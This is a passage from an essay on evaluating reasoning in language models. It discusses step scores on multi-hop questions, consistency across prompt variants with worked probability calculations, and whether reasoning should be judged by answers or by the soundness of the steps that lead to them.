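The same calculation gives an average of about 76% for the 15 models with published step scores. Lucky guesses can therefore explain a drop from 100% to about 76%. The remaining drop of about 16 points is better evidence that the models fail to combine steps.

The fourth step was the hardest for every model, even when the models were given the correct earlier answers. Across models, the error rate on that step was about 28% with correct earlier answers and 33% when the models had to use their own, so most of the difficulty at the end of these chains comes from the last step itself. Comparing only long questions with short ones could make this look like an effect of length.

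Step scores can also help explain gains from training. Qwen3-8B's accuracy on *Omanic* rose from 25.7% to 53.6% after training on about 10,000 similar questions. Gu and colleagues argue that the training mainly taught it to use earlier answers to narrow down later ones. The untrained model reached 56.4% when it wrote out its reasoning, so it must already have had many of the facts it needed. But its original 25.7% was no better than chance, and half of the training examples were multiple-choice questions, so part of the gain may have come from learning the format.

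### Asking the same thing again

A model that can perform an operation should be able to do so repeatedly, even when the prompt changes slightly. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Humanity's First Exam* with 544 prompts that most people find easy. The prompts form 136 families of four, each with an original and three close variants that change details such as names, the order of clauses or the layout of a picture. Eighteen models each attempted every prompt six times.

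If a model is right in c of its six attempts at a prompt, its single-try accuracy is c/6. The chance that four attempts drawn from the six are all right is

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With five right answers out of six, single-try accuracy is 83%, but the chance of four right answers in a row is only 5/15, or 33%. Multiplying this chance across the four prompts in a family gives the strictest score, which requires 16 right answers out of 16.

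| Model | Single try (%) | All 16 attempts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8 | 92.4 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8 | 85.8 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6 | 80.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4 | 73.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2 | 63.0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8 | 25.6 |

The gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 grows from 6.6 points on a single try to 29.4 points over 16 attempts. Neither figure measures ability alone, because Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer in 1.6% of its attempts. Without these refusals, its strict score would be 67.4%.

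A model that lacks an ability should fail most of the prompts in a family together. Kelly and colleagues found little sign of this. Gemini 4 Carbon got all four attempts right on 93.8% of prompts. If its failures on the four prompts in a family were independent, it would pass all four in 77.4% of families (0.938⁴), close to the actual 80.5%. But a small change can make a question much harder, so the failures are not purely random. In one spatial reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant.

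These scores probably overstate how often the models fail on simple tasks, because the selection kept only prompts that at least one model failed. They also reflect vision more than logic, since 73% of wrong answers come from misinterpreting images. Only two of the 136 families test logical deduction. On the mathematical and rule-following tasks, which are closest to graph queries, the strict scores of the nine best models range from 83.3% to 98.3%.

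In 8% of the wrong answers, the model accepted a false premise or solved the familiar version of a puzzle after the prompt had changed a crucial detail. These errors help distinguish memory from reasoning, because a test with only the familiar version would have counted the remembered solution as correct.

The same method would also work for graph queries. For "Who acted in A but not in B?", the variants could change the names, reverse the order of the two conditions or shuffle the triples. A symbolic engine would answer all of them correctly, so any inconsistency would come from the language model.

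Low scores need to be interpreted as carefully as high ones. Kelly and colleagues cite AI-assisted, formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics, so the low scores of 2023 models do not show a general limit.

### Whether the process must be sound

On one view, a model is reasoning if it correctly answers new queries on random graphs, in several wordings and at several depths. There are far too many possible graphs and queries for it to have memorised the answers, so it must have some general way of computing intersections and complements. Whether it works the same way as a person or a database is a separate question. People credit each other with reasoning on much the same evidence, since they can't observe each other's thoughts directly either.

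The opposing view is that a right answer counts as reasoning only if the steps leading to it are valid. Arakelyan (2024) comes close to this view in the thesis *Reasoning Inconsistencies and How to Mitigate Them in Deep Learning*. Arakelyan argues that models' internal processes remain poorly understood even as their performance improves, and that systematic flaws in those processes can show up as contradictory answers or failures on similar tasks. One experiment tests whether a model's judgement changes when a statement is reworded without changing its meaning. In the thesis's FLARE system, a language model writes a plan, then code, then a simulated search, so that researchers can check whether the search uses the same facts and relations as the code.

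A practical difficulty for this view is that the written steps may not have produced the answer. Kelly and colleagues identified 132 cases in which a model, usually a small one, made a mistake while following a simple procedure on text. In 42 of them, the model worked out the correct result step by step and then gave a different final answer. Someone checking only the steps would have judged these responses sound. On *Omanic*, a model can also get a step wrong and still choose the right final option.

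The first view also has a difficulty, because no test covers every case. If a model answers 300 randomly chosen queries without a mistake, its true error rate could still be about 1%, because a model with that rate would answer all 300 correctly about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). The result also provides little evidence about kinds of query that the test did not include.

LARK's faulty wording for negation shows how judging a model by its answer and judging it by its steps can lead to different conclusions. In the film graph, a model that followed the wording literally would still correctly answer "Which films were directed by people who acted in A but not in B?", because both the correct set of people and the wrong one lead to film B. Someone who checked only that answer would credit the model with understanding negation, while someone who checked the steps would not. Both would find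 the error if the question were "Who acted in A but not in B?", because the faulty method would name the wrong people. A test therefore needs enough queries on which the likely faulty methods give wrong answers.
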